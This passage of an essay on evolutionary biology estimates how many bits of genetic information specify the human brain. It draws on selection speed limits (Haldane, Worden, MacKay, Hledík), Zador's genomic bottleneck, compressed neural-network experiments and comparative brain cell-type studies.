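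Pratas and Pinho applied the idea to whole chromosomes in *A conditional compression distance that unveils insights of the genomic evolution* (2014). No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so they built a compression program as a substitute. It first reads a chimpanzee chromosome and counts how often each letter follows each run of 4 to 15 letters. It then compresses a human chromosome using those counts and new ones from the human sequence. The better the chimpanzee chromosome predicts the human one, the fewer bits the compressed human chromosome takes.

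Pratas and Pinho compressed each chromosome in a human-chimpanzee pair using the other as a reference, because the two directions can give very different answers. They then divided the larger of the two compressed sizes by the compressed size of whichever chromosome took more bits on its own. This ratio is close to 0 for identical sequences and close to 1 for unrelated ones. Most human chromosomes were closest to the chimpanzee chromosome with the same number. Human chromosome 2 matched two chimpanzee chromosomes, as expected, because it formed when two ancestral chromosomes fused.

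The number of bits separating two genomes depends on which one you have and which one you want. For example, *Alu* elements caused 492 deletions in the human lineage, removing about 400,000 letters. To make these deletions in the ancestor's genome, you would need only their positions and lengths, about 20,000 bits in all. To reverse them in the human genome, you would have to put the lost letters back, which could take 800,000 bits.

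The human-side rows of the table start from the genome of the common ancestor. Nobody has that genome, though geneticists can infer most of it from living apes. A list of changes starting from a living chimpanzee's genome would also have to reverse any chimpanzee-side changes that affect learning. With that starting point, a complete list would grow from 183 million bits to 330 million, but the list for learning might hardly grow if the ancestor learned about as well as a chimpanzee does.

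The 212,000 bits (27 kilobytes) for 10,000 substitutions are 0.0035 percent of the 6 billion bits needed to spell out a human genome. A conditional description can be this short because the receiver already has nearly everything, so its length doesn't measure how much information it takes to describe a human brain. If the receiver had both the human and the chimpanzee genome on file, a single bit would be enough to choose the human one, however complicated a human is.

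The list also assumes a fertilised egg with working proteins, and then a womb, because DNA can't build a brain without them. The experiments in which human HARs worked in chimpanzee cells suggest that an ape's cells could use the human edits, but they tested only short pieces of DNA in cells in a dish. Nobody has tested whether an ape embryo with thousands of human edits would develop normally in an ape's womb.

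The list also leaves out upbringing. Nielsen points out that children need good food and a stimulating environment to reach their potential, and the LessWrong commenter treats language and the rest of culture as a separate "training dataset" that the 25,000 bits don't include. Yudkowsky thinks culture carries much less intricate information than DNA. In a comment under his essay, he cites Kanzi, a bonobo raised among people, who became smarter than other apes in some ways but was still far from human.

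## How many bits could natural selection have written since the split?

Since nobody knows how many DNA differences matter, it helps to have an estimate that doesn't depend on counting them. Natural selection works only because some individuals leave more offspring than others. Apes have few offspring, which should limit how much selection could change in 240,000 generations. Biologists have argued about that limit since the 1950s, and published estimates of it differ by at least several hundredfold.

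### One bit for half the offspring

Suppose every pair of parents has four offspring, of which two survive to breed, so the population stays the same size. Selection favors a type of individual most strongly when all of its members survive, which makes the type's share of the survivors twice its share of the newborns.

Suppose one newborn in 1,024 has some useful combination of traits. If selection can at most double that share each generation, it needs at least ten generations to give the combination to everyone, because doubling 1/1,024 ten times gives 1. Picking one option out of 1,024 takes ten bits, so selection supplies at most one bit per generation. In practice it supplies less, because many deaths are accidents unrelated to genes.

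### Haldane's cost of selection

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane asked how many deaths it takes to replace one version of a gene with a better one. Nelson (2015), in *Haldane’s Dilemma*, works through the argument. Let *p* be the share of the population with the new version and *q* the share with the old one, and let those with the old version leave a fraction *s* fewer offspring. Each generation, a fraction *sq* of the population fails to breed because of the difference, and *p* rises by about *spq*. An increase of d*p* therefore costs d*p*/*p* in deaths. Adding this up from the starting frequency *p*₀ until everyone has the new version gives

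total deaths = −ln *p*₀, in multiples of the population size

The total number of deaths doesn't depend on the strength of selection, because weaker selection causes fewer deaths per generation but takes more generations. If the new version of a gene starts at a frequency of one in 10,000, the total is 9.2 times the population size. In animals with two copies of each gene, this doubles to 18.4 times if one copy of the new version gives half the benefit. If one copy gives no benefit, the total rises to about 10,000 times the population size, because hardly any animals have two copies of a rare version.

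Haldane took 30 times the population size as the typical number of selective deaths needed for one gene variant to replace another, and supposed that selection could remove 10 percent of each generation. At that rate a substitution takes 300 generations, which allows 800 substitutions in the human lineage if 240,000 generations have passed since the split. Nelson allows for up to 500,000 generations, which gives 1,667 substitutions, and doubts that so few changes could explain what is distinctive about humans.

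The geneticist Motoo Kimura connected this cost to information in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that something would occur by chance. Spreading a version from a frequency of one in 10,000 to the whole population therefore adds log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. Haldane's 9.2 is the same quantity calculated with natural logarithms. In Kimura's terms, Haldane's typical cost of 30 is 43 bits, and removing 10 percent of each generation supplies about 0.14 bits per generation. Over 240,000 generations, that comes to 35,000 bits, or 4.3 kilobytes.

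Both the 30 and the 10 percent were rough guesses. Kimura and Crow, in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, report the mathematician William Feller's objection that the true cost may be much lower, because Haldane ignored the effect of selection on population size. A more serious problem is that Kimura equated cost with information. According to de Vladar and Barton (2011), in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, this holds for organisms that reproduce without sex but fails once sex reshuffles genes.

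### A limit shared by the whole body

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit he first published in 1995, which he believes does hold with sexual reproduction. If each pair has *N* offspring, the long-term gain is at most about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation, so four offspring per pair give one bit and eight give two. Nelson gets an equivalent result, 1.3 bits per generation for five children per woman. That is enough to spread a new mutation through a whole population of 10,000 every ten generations, or 24,000 times since the split, which is thirty times as often as Haldane's figures allow.

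At one bit per generation, selection could have supplied 240,000 bits since the split, or 30 kilobytes. The brain has to share that total with the rest of the body, including the immune system, teeth, muscles and skin. If the brain got a tenth, as Worden supposes for illustration, it would have gained 24,000 bits, or 3 kilobytes. This is close to the LessWrong commenter's 25,000 bits for 250 HARs, but only by coincidence, since one figure depends on a guess at the brain's share and the other on a guess at the number of HARs.

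Worden puts the design of any animal brain at no more than about 10 million bits. He notes that the human brain's rapid enlargement took only about 2 million years, less than 1 percent of the time that brains have been evolving. Given his limit, he concludes that the human brain has at most a few percent more design information than other primate brains, and that language must have been built mainly from abilities primates already had.

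His own numbers give even less. Two million years is about 80,000 generations. (The postscript has 10,000, which would make each generation 200 years long.) At a tenth of a bit per generation, selection would supply 8,000 bits, or less than 0.1 percent of 10 million. To reach "a few percent", it would have to supply about three bits per generation, all of them affecting the brain.

Worden also rejects a theory by Bolhuis, Chomsky and colleagues that language depended on one sudden change within the last 200,000 years. He calculates that if the change needed 24 bits, the chance of it appearing in a population of about 10,000 was roughly 1 in 2,000. But he says a theory can safely be dismissed when it needs an event with odds below one in a billion, and 1 in 2,000 is far higher than that. If the odds were 1 in 2,000 per generation, the change would probably have appeared several times in 200,000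 years.

Another problem is that Worden's limit counts information in traits instead of DNA. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species in which half do, and halving the spread of body weights also adds a bit. By this definition, changing the average without changing the spread adds nothing, so human brains could have tripled in size without using any of the 30 kilobytes.

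### What sex changes

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model in which a sexually reproducing population gains far more than one bit per generation. Worden wrote his postscript to rebut it. In the model, a genome has *G* letters, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies.

If each of *G* letters starts out equally likely to be good or bad, the average individual has *G*/2 good letters, with a standard deviation of √*G*/2. The top half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the middle, so removing the bottom half raises the average by about 0.4√*G*. For 1,000 letters, that is a gain of nearly 13 good letters in one generation.

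Without sex, this can't continue for long. The survivors' offspring are copies of their parents, so the population soon runs out of variation and has to wait for new mutations. With sex, each child gets a random half of each parent's genome. This reshuffling, called recombination, combines good letters from different parents and restores the spread, so the next round of selection can raise the average by a similar amount. *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations* finds that recombination adds variation, as a higher mutation rate would, but without lowering average fitness.

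The gains shrink as good letters become common, and everyone has all of them after about 2√*G* generations, which is about 60 for a genome of 1,000 letters. By the doubling argument, this should have taken 1,000 generations, because a random genome has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of having only good letters.

The doubling argument fails because it leaves out recombination. Selection can at most double the share of newborns with any one complete genome, but recombination then makes new genomes out of the survivors' DNA. In the example, the first round of selection raises the average frequency of the good letters from 50 to about 51.3 percent. After recombination, a genome with all 1,000 good letters is roughly 60 billion times as likely as it was before selection.

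MacKay's limit wouldn't have held back human evolution. If 10,000 DNA letters mattered, selection of this kind could set them all in about 200 generations. It could set 100 million letters in about 20,000 generations, less than a tenth of the time since the split.

Haldane's side has an argument against so many changes at once, which Nelson takes from the biologist George Williams. Suppose 10,000 genes are being replaced, each new version increases offspring by 1 percent, and a typical individual still has the old type at 1,000 of them. Someone with no old types would have to leave over 23,000 times as many offspring as the typical individual. That would be impossible for a mammal, but no such individual would exist, because with random mating nearly everyone would have between 900 and 1,100 old types. In a population of 10,000, the person with the fewest might have 890, and would leave about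 three times as many offspring as average.

### Is fitness additive?

Worden mainly objects that MacKay adds up the effects of separate letters, which Worden calls absurd. A protein's shape isn't the sum of its parts. In a chain of chemical reactions, every enzyme has to work, so fitness is more like a product than a sum. A brain needs particular cells to connect to other particular cells, and one wrong detail can ruin the whole design.

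Multiplying the letters' effects on fitness, instead of adding them, makes no difference to MacKay's model. If each good letter multiplies fitness by 1.01, the individuals with the most good letters are still the fittest, so the same half survives. Epistasis, in which the effect of one letter depends on which other letters are present, could make a difference.

*Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution* (Andrews and Salzberg, 2004) gives equations for a version with epistasis. Letters come in pairs, and a pair helps only if its two letters match, so no letter is good or bad by itself. While both letters are exactly equally common, recombination undoes all of selection's progress. Once one letter is slightly more common, selection increases the imbalance. With 500 pairs and one letter starting at 50.5 percent, nearly every pair matches after about 160 generations, according to the equations.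 Each pair goes from an even chance of matching to near certainty, which is one bit, so the gain is about three bits per generation. MacKay's additive model averages about 16 bits per generation with the same number of letters. Epistasis slows selection a lot here, but the rate stays above one bit per generation.

Much stronger epistasis does stop it. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) discusses a model in which every letter affects the value of every other. Beneficial mutations spread one at a time until no single change would help. For a genome of *L* letters, this happens after only about ln(3*L* − 1) mutations, which is about 17 for a bacterium with 5 million letters and would be about 23 for 3 billion letters.

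Real genomes lie somewhere in between, probably much closer to the additive end when selection acts on a trait like brain size. Such traits depend on many small genetic effects, and breeders have repeatedly moved them far outside their original range within a few dozen generations. Worden's objection is more convincing for a new mechanism that needs several parts at once. A mutation that makes a brain 0.1 percent larger can spread by itself, but half of a new circuit may be useless without the other half.

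He is also right that selection has to wait for good mutations, whereas MacKay's model starts with them already present. In a population with an effective size of 10,000, a particular change to a particular letter occurs about once every 12,000 generations, or about 20 times since the split. If the change gives carriers 1 percent more offspring, each occurrence has about a 2 percent chance of spreading to everyone, so the chance that one has done so by now is only about one in three. Selection can still enlarge a brain quickly if a million different mutations would help, but any particular one may not arise and spread in time.

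### Selected information

These arguments are hard to compare because the authors measure different things. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, offer a definition that covers most of them. Imagine running evolution many times from the same start, with selection and without it. Selected information is the number of bits by which selection shifts the range of outcomes. If an outcome *u* has probability ψ(*u*) with selection and φ(*u*) without it, then

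*D* = Σ ψ(*u*) log₂ [ψ(*u*)/φ(*u*)]

Suppose that without selection all four letters are equally likely at some position, and that with selection the position always ends up as G. Then *D* = log₂ 4, or two bits. If selection shifts the odds between two versions from 50:50 to 55:45, *D* is only 0.007 bits.

The outcomes can be the states of a whole population, the genomes of individuals or their traits. Selected information is always at least as large for populations as for genomes, and at least as large for genomes as for traits, so an upper limit for populations also applies to genomes and traits.

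Selection can contribute far less information than it takes to list the genetic changes. In the earlier example, 5,500 small increases and 4,500 small decreases made the brain almost three times as large. Listing those 10,000 changes takes 212,000 bits, but selection contributed only about 72 bits, at 0.007 bits per change. The remaining bits record which mutations happened to occur and spread. Even at Haldane's rate of 0.14 bits per generation, selection could supply 72 bits in about 500 generations, so no speed limit rules out a large increase in brain size since the split.

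Hledík and colleagues then prove a limit on how fast selected information can grow. They measure the cost of selection, *C*, by how far selection changes the odds that a given individual becomes a parent. If half the population can't breed and the rest breed equally, *C* is one bit. In a population of size *N* in which selection acts on both parents, the gain per generation is at most

2*NC*

The older limits leave out the factor of *N*, whose origin can be illustrated with a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time. Each toss differs from a fair one by only 0.0003 bits. But after 10,000 tosses, heads will be in the majority about 98 percent of the time, compared with half the time for a fair coin, a difference of 0.84 bits. A coin that always lands heads differs from a fair one by a full bit per toss, but it makes a majority of heads only slightly more certain, because the first few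 thousand tosses already decide the majority.

Choosing parents works in the same way. When selection is weak, each of the thousands of choices nudges a gene's frequency, and the nudges add up. When selection is so strong that only carriers of one mutation can breed, every choice repeats the same information. Hledík and colleagues find that weak selection can gain up to *N* bits per unit of cost, but strong selection of this kind can gain as little as one. Kimura and Worden got their strict limits by assuming that chance doesn't affect gene frequencies, which is realistic only when selection is strong or populations are enormous.

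A simulation by Hledík and colleagues shows how large the gap can be. They followed 40 individuals with 1,000 genes. Each gene had two versions, one of which raised fitness by 1 percent. The effects multiplied, and parents' genes mixed freely. The population reached and kept 88 bits of selected information at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation. At one bit of information per bit of cost, the 5,000 generations before the measurements began would have supplied about 6 bits, plus a little more for the early generations, when individuals differed more.

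For humans, they assume an effective population size of 10,000 and a modest cost of 0.03, which gives a limit of 600 bits per generation. Since the split, that would come to 144 million bits, or 18 megabytes, 600 times the total at one bit per generation. But they think a population is unlikely to have gained information that fast, because some selection was probably strong, and selection in one direction may later have reversed. New mutations at any given letter also arise far more slowly in humans than they did in the simulated population.

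### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

Yudkowsky used the one-bit limit in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) to estimate how much information a mammal's genome could keep despite copying errors. He reasoned that removing each harmful mutation must eventually take one death or failure to breed. Mammals make about one copying error per 100 million letters per generation. If selection supplies one bit per generation, he concluded, it can protect at most about 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes at two bits per letter.

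He then wrote a program to check the argument, but it didn't give the expected result. The program paired parents at random, gave each pair four children, and kept the fitter half of the population. The computer scientist Wei Dai rewrote it and reported that the amount of information a population could keep scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If so, the whole human genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a note to the essay asking readers not to cite his calculation.

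A later summary on LessWrong explains the error. Even if each mutation leads to one death, that death can remove many other mutations too. If individuals have *n* harmful mutations on average, the worse half of the population has about √*n* more than the better half. Removing the worse half therefore removes roughly √*n* mutations per survivor, so the population can carry many more important letters than he thought. De Vladar and Barton give the same scaling, with a population at mutation rate μ able to maintain up to 1/μ genes without sex and up to 1/μ² with it.

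Real selection is much less precise than selection in the program, so the inverse square is an upper extreme. But Hledík and colleagues find that weak selection can also exceed the old limit, and that a typical population could maintain far more bits than its genome can hold. Yudkowsky still thought that about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution. In the comments, he said that the speed limit was "definitely not" a limit on the number of altered DNA letters.

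### How fast have humans adapted?

Nelson collects several older estimates of how many substitutions spread because they were useful. Fay and colleagues estimated about one adaptive substitution every 200 years over the last 30 million years, which would make 30,000 in the human lineage since the split. Lumsden and Wilson proposed one per thousand years, or 6,000. Hawks and colleagues got about one every two years, but they were studying recent human evolution, when a growing population produced many more mutations, so their rate can't be extended back 6 million years.

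Nelson criticises these estimates for ignoring Haldane's limit. That limit is based on two guesses, so conflict with it is a poor reason to reject a measurement. A better reason for caution is that methods for detecting selection can mistake other processes for it, such as GC-biased gene conversion.

Calculating the number from mutation rates doesn't give a reliable answer either. Nelson assumes that one new mutation in a million is beneficial, a figure from experiments with bacteria, and that a beneficial mutation typically raises fitness by 0.01 percent. That gives about 100 beneficial substitutions in 10 million years. If one in 10,000 were beneficial and the typical benefit were 1 percent, the same formula would give 990,000. Nobody has measured either quantity well enough in humans to choose between these estimates.

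The 6,000 to 30,000 substitutions represent about 52,000 to 260,000 bits for the whole body. With an effective population size of 10,000, a neutral mutation has a 1 in 20,000 chance of spreading to everyone. A mutation that gives carriers 1 percent more offspring has a chance of about 1 in 50, which is 400 times as high, so each substitution represents about log₂ 400, or 8.6 bits.

| Limit or estimate | Per generation | Since the split, whole body |
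|---|---|---|
| Haldane's cost | 0.14 bits | 35,000 bits (4.3 kilobytes) |
| Adaptive substitutions, older estimates | 0.2 to 1.1 bits | 52,000 to 260,000 bits (6 to 32 kilobytes) |
| Worden, four offspring per pair | 1 bit | 240,000 bits (30 kilobytes) |
| Hledík and colleagues, example for humans | 600 bits | 144 million bits (18 megabytes) |
| MacKay, 100 million letters | about 10,000 bits at most | no limit in practice |

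Selection could have driven all 10,000 of the plausible brain changes. At 8.6 bits each, they would need 86,000 bits, or 0.36 bits per generation, which fits within the one-bit limit if about a third of all selection acted on the brain. A hundred thousand such changes would need 3.6 bits per generation. Under Worden's rule, that rate would require about 24 offspring per pair, far more than any ape has, but it is well within the limit that Hledík and colleagues prove. Nielsen's 125 million bits for the brain would require 520 bits per generation, close to the 600 in an example that Hledík and colleagues consider unrealistically fast.

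The amount of selected information for the brain is most likely between a few kilobytes and a few tens of kilobytes. It could be less if most of the change was in brain size, and the only proven upper limit is in the megabytes.

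## How much of the human brain's specification is older than the split?

A few tens of kilobytes is very little compared with the genetic information the human lineage already had when it split from the chimpanzee's. The common ancestor had an ape's brain, and its genome contained most of what it takes to build a human one. Primates have preserved about 157 million letters of DNA. About 360,000 of these have changed in the human lineage since the split, and the other 99.8 percent are the same as in the ancestor.

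### A ceiling on the inherited instructions

If any of the four letters would work equally well at some position, that position holds no useful information. The constrained share of the genome therefore sets a rough limit on how many instructions the ancestor could pass on. Most published estimates of that share fall between 3 and 13 percent. At 10 percent, about 300 million letters matter, and at two bits each they hold at most

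300,000,000 × 2 = 600,000,000 bits

or 75 megabytes. That is three times the 25 megabytes that Yudkowsky calculated in 2007 and later asked readers not to cite.

The true figure is lower than 600 million bits, because many constrained letters hold less than two bits. A position where two of the four letters work equally well holds only one. The 600 million bits also cover the whole body, and the brain's share is hard to determine because most genes work in several organs. *Whole-genome duplication shaped cell-type evolution in the vertebrate brain* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 6,206 human genes that survive from duplications of the entire genome early in vertebrate history, and found 5,907 of them active in the brain. Many such genes do routine work. For example, a brain needs a gene for getting energy out of sugar, but that gene has no bearing on how the neurons connect.

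If the average constrained letter holds one bit and a third of those letters help to specify the brain, the brain's inherited instructions would come to 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes. Both assumptions are guesses. Worden estimates that the design of any animal brain takes at most 10 million bits, a tenth as much.

### The genomic bottleneck

None of these amounts is anywhere near enough to list the brain's connections, as Nielsen also argued. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck, and estimates its size in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. Picking the target of one connection from 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A full list would therefore take

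10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The whole genome can hold 6 billion bits, about 600,000 times too few to list every connection in the brain. The constrained part is about 6 million times too small. Even if every neuron connected only to its nearest 100,000 neighbours, so that picking a target took 17 bits instead of 37, the list would still need 1.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

A genome can have room for all the wiring of a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a table showing which neurons connect takes about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold 200 million bits, enough to specify every connection, and the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

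Human genes have to supply rules instead, which can be far shorter than the wiring they produce. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. In embryos, molecules on the surface of neurons help growing fibres find suitable partners, and development can repeat one small circuit many times. Neuroscientists have long speculated that the neocortex consists of many copies of a single basic circuit. If so, a larger cortex needs more copies of that circuit but hardly any more genetic instructions.

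Zador also gives a very different kind of rule: find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This rule takes one sentence to state but an enormous amount of computing to carry out. So a short genetic rule may leave most of the computation to another process, such as years of learning.

Zador thinks the human genome could have grown much larger, which would have loosened the bottleneck, since the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as long as ours. The lungfish is weak evidence, though, because most of the extra DNA in very large genomes consists of repeats, and selection would have to keep any additional useful letters free of errors. Zador also thinks our genome's small size may be an advantage because it favours general rules over detailed ones.

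### Inherited wiring and fast learning

Zador's main claim is that most animal behaviour comes from wiring rules in the genome rather than from clever learning during life. Spiders hatch ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by a mother of another species still dig like their biological parents.

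He also argues from the amount of experience available. Researchers used more than 10 million labelled examples to train one program to answer questions about images. A child who asked one question every second, day and night, would need about four months to collect that many answers. Children must therefore learn mainly in some other way. They might have a powerful method of learning from unlabelled experience, but a colt doesn't have time to learn to walk that way.

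Inherited wiring can also make learning faster. Rats have place cells, neurons that become active when the animal is in a particular spot. These cells form a map the first time a pup explores outside the nest. The tendency to make maps is therefore innate, but the contents of each map depend on where the pup goes. Monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces when they first see them, though they still have to learn which face belongs to whom. Zador suggests that human language also relies on inherited circuits, which let a child quickly learn the words and grammar of any language.

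Evolution should favour innate skill when it is good enough. Zador compares a species that starts life at 98 percent of its adult ability with one that starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up. If both reach the same adult level, the first will outcompete the second because fewer of its young die before they can breed. Learning is worth the delay when it leads to greater adult ability. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

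The spiders and deer mice are good evidence that a genome can store complicated skills. They are weaker evidence about people, who, as Zador acknowledges, spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. The place cells and the monkeys are more relevant, because in both cases inherited structure helps an animal learn something that varies from one life to the next.

### A small "genome" for artificial networks

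Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues later tested whether a short description can encode a skill. They used artificial neural networks, programs made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A large network performed a task, and a much smaller network served as its genome. Each unit in the large network had a label made of zeros and ones. Given the labels of two units, the small network produced the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair built the large network.

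The researchers trained the two together:

1. They trained the large network on its task for a short time.
2. They trained the small network to reproduce the large network's new connection strengths.
3. They rebuilt the large network from the small one, losing whatever the small one had failed to capture.
4. They repeated the cycle, 500 times in the image tasks.

Then they measured how well the rebuilt network performed before it had any training of its own.

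| Task | Compression | Score before training | Score with random connections | Score after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 10% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 10% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 10% | 89% |

The 94 percent score came from a genome of 1,973 numbers, which replaced 636,010. At 32 bits each, the 1,973 numbers take up about 63,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes. When the researchers shuffled the rebuilt network's connection strengths, its first score fell to chance, so the small network must have captured how the connections were arranged as well as how strong they tended to be.

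The method also worked for tasks that involve acting. In the video game *BeamRider*, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost as well from the start as a trained one. The network controlling a simulated cheetah was much smaller before compression, at 6,092 numbers, and when compressed 4.9-fold it made the cheetah run well from the start. Uncompressed networks often moved the cheetah forward in odd ways, such as tumbling or gliding upside down, while the compressed ones made it run normally. When the researchers raised gravity by half, the compressed networks did badly at first but recovered much faster than the uncompressed ones, which had to unlearn their odd ways of moving.

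Results on new image tasks were mixed. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed the learning of clothing types, compared with starting from random connections. But a genome trained on photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the images to one. Copying the full network, which contained 92 times as many numbers as the genome, gave the same reduction.

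Most of the useful material was in the early layers, which pick out general features of images. With only the first layer transferred, the compressed version reached a score of 50 percent in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from nothing.

On the photographs, compression gave the network a head start, but from there it learned no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score. This may be the most important result for comparing apes and humans, because a human infant has no head start over a chimpanzee in most skills, and the difference to explain is how much further the child can go. The results for the cheetah and the house numbers are more encouraging, since a compact genome did help with something new.

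The compression was also only a few thousandfold, while a human genome needs at least several hundred thousandfold. The smallest possible genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, so large networks might compress much further, but nobody has shown this at the scale of a brain. In every cycle, the researchers also fed learned connection strengths directly back into the genome, which evolution can't do. The experiment is good evidence that short descriptions of skilled networks exist, but it doesn't show how easily natural selection could find them.

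### What vertebrates had 500 million years ago

Natural selection had a long time to produce the genetic instructions for the human brain. Vertebrates appeared about 500 million years ago. Lampreys are jawless fish whose lineage split from ours early in vertebrate history, so a feature that lampreys and humans share is probably nearly as old as vertebrates, unless it evolved twice.

Zhu and colleagues compared gene activity in single brain cells from humans, mice, lizards and lampreys. They sorted the cells into families according to the genes that control each cell's identity, then matched groups of similar cells between species. About 76 percent of the matches between neurons, and 91 percent of those between other brain cells, joined groups in the same family. Most neurons in amphioxus, a small fishlike animal without a backbone, resembled several vertebrate families at once. The researchers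 conclude that most families of vertebrate brain cells arose in early vertebrates, after the split from amphioxus, and have lasted since.

However, inhibitory neurons in the lamprey hindbrain matched those of other vertebrates poorly, and lampreys had no convincing counterpart to oligodendrocytes, the cells that insulate nerve fibres. The amphioxus sample had fewer than 6,000 cells, so some of its neurons may look less specialised than they are.

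A second comparison covers the basal ganglia, structures deep in the forebrain that are important for learning and help an animal choose between actions. Their main input region, the striatum, contains two types of neuron that respond differently to dopamine, a chemical involved in signalling reward. In *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (2026), He, Streelman and Qiu analysed about 300,000 forebrain cells from eleven species, from lamprey to human. Neurons resembling those of the striatum grouped together across the vertebrates, and their shared gene activity included the patterns that define the two dopamine-responsive types. This suggests that the basic machinery for learning from reward is about as old as vertebrates.

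The method may exaggerate the similarity. To make the datasets comparable, the team used a program that removes differences caused by laboratories and equipment. The data for most species came from separate studies, so the program could also have removed some real differences between species.

The cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, is probably somewhat younger, because lampreys have at most a rudimentary one. Its outer layer develops from the same part of the embryo, by an equivalent process, in mammals, birds and reptiles, so their last common ancestor, which lived about 320 million years ago, presumably had this layer too.

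The brain's long-distance wiring is old too. The right side of the human brain receives most of its information from the left side of the body and controls the limbs on that side. *Why is the right side of the brain responsible for the left* (Wang, 2026) traces this pattern through living vertebrates. Signals from each side of the visual field cross to the opposite side of the midbrain in every vertebrate with published data, and pathways for touch, hearing and movement crossed before mammals existed. Wang proposes that the neocortex adopted the crossed layout because it could then connect to existing circuits. That explanation is speculative, but it seems well supported that the neocortex was added late, to a brain that could already see, move and learn.

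### One ancestor, several forebrains

The neocortex develops from the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. Birds and reptiles also have a pallium, but it looks very different from ours. In birds, most of it forms clusters of neurons instead of layers. Yet crows make accurate decisions about twice as fast as primates in comparable tasks, according to The Transmitter's *Crows have brains 'in the fast lane'* (2026).

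Mammals, birds and reptiles all process sensory information in the pallium through a similar chain of neurons. One group receives signals from the thalamus, a relay station below the pallium. A second group combines these signals, and a third sends the result out of the pallium. Some biologists think all three lineages inherited this circuit from their common ancestor. The neurons use several of the same control genes, which supports the idea.

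Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, found evidence in how the sensory circuits develop that birds and mammals evolved them separately. They injected chick embryos with a chemical that newly formed cells take up, to work out when each neuron formed. In one of the chick's two sensory circuits, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, whereas in mice other cortical neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse cortex join the circuit and combine signals, but the last to form in this part of the chick's brain stay outside the circuit. The chick and mouse circuits also grow from different regions of the embryonic pallium. Geckos have one circuit that forms in the mouse's order and another that forms in the chick's.

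The inhibitory neurons in these circuits were very similar in chicks and mice, but the excitatory neurons, which carry signals onward, had mostly diverged. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the lineages separately evolved similar advanced sensory circuits.

Other recent comparisons broadly agree:

- Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles. Excitatory neurons in and around the hippocampus, which is important for memory, were also similar. Those elsewhere in the pallium had diverged, although some in birds still resembled neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.
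- *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* reports that the enhancer sequences that define inhibitory neurons and non-neuronal cells are very similar across the three groups.
- Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, compared turtles with geckos. They found several pallial regions that the common ancestor of mammals, birds and reptiles probably had.

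Excitatory neurons as a broad class are very old, but many of the specific types in a human cortex are found only in mammals. This distinction mostly explains why the findings above can seem to conflict with the comparison of eleven vertebrates, which found that all the main forebrain cell types are ancient.

Mammals also have more intermediate progenitors, dividing cells that increase the number of neurons. Jiménez and colleagues detected none in developing turtles, and Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found no clear counterpart in chicks. Intermediate progenitors are basal progenitors, the class of cells that *ARHGAP11B* increases in chimpanzee organoids. At least one of the best-supported human changes therefore acts on a kind of cell that mammals already had and that birds seem to lack.

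The mammalian cortex has kept evolving since. *Comparative transcriptomics reveals differences in cortical cell type organization* (Gorzek and Trachtenberg, 2026) compares the visual cortex of mice with that of opossums, whose ancestors branched off early in mammalian history. The layers are broadly alike in the two species, but upper-layer neurons differ more from lower-layer neurons in mice than in opossums.

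### A general learner with few innate contents

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), an essay on LessWrong, argues that old brain structures are mostly equipment for learning, rather than stores of inherited knowledge. Cannell thinks the genome supplies the machinery for learning, a reward system, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and that a person learns all the significant mental skills. He contrasts this with evolved modularity, his name for the view that the mind consists largely of innate programs for particular problems, such as recognising faces or choosing a mate.

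Cannell's best evidence comes from ferrets. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of young ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound. The cells there began responding to lines and edges, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use them to see, though not quite as well as normal ferrets. Some blind people have learned to find their way by listening to the echoes of clicks, and they process the echoes partly in the visual cortex.

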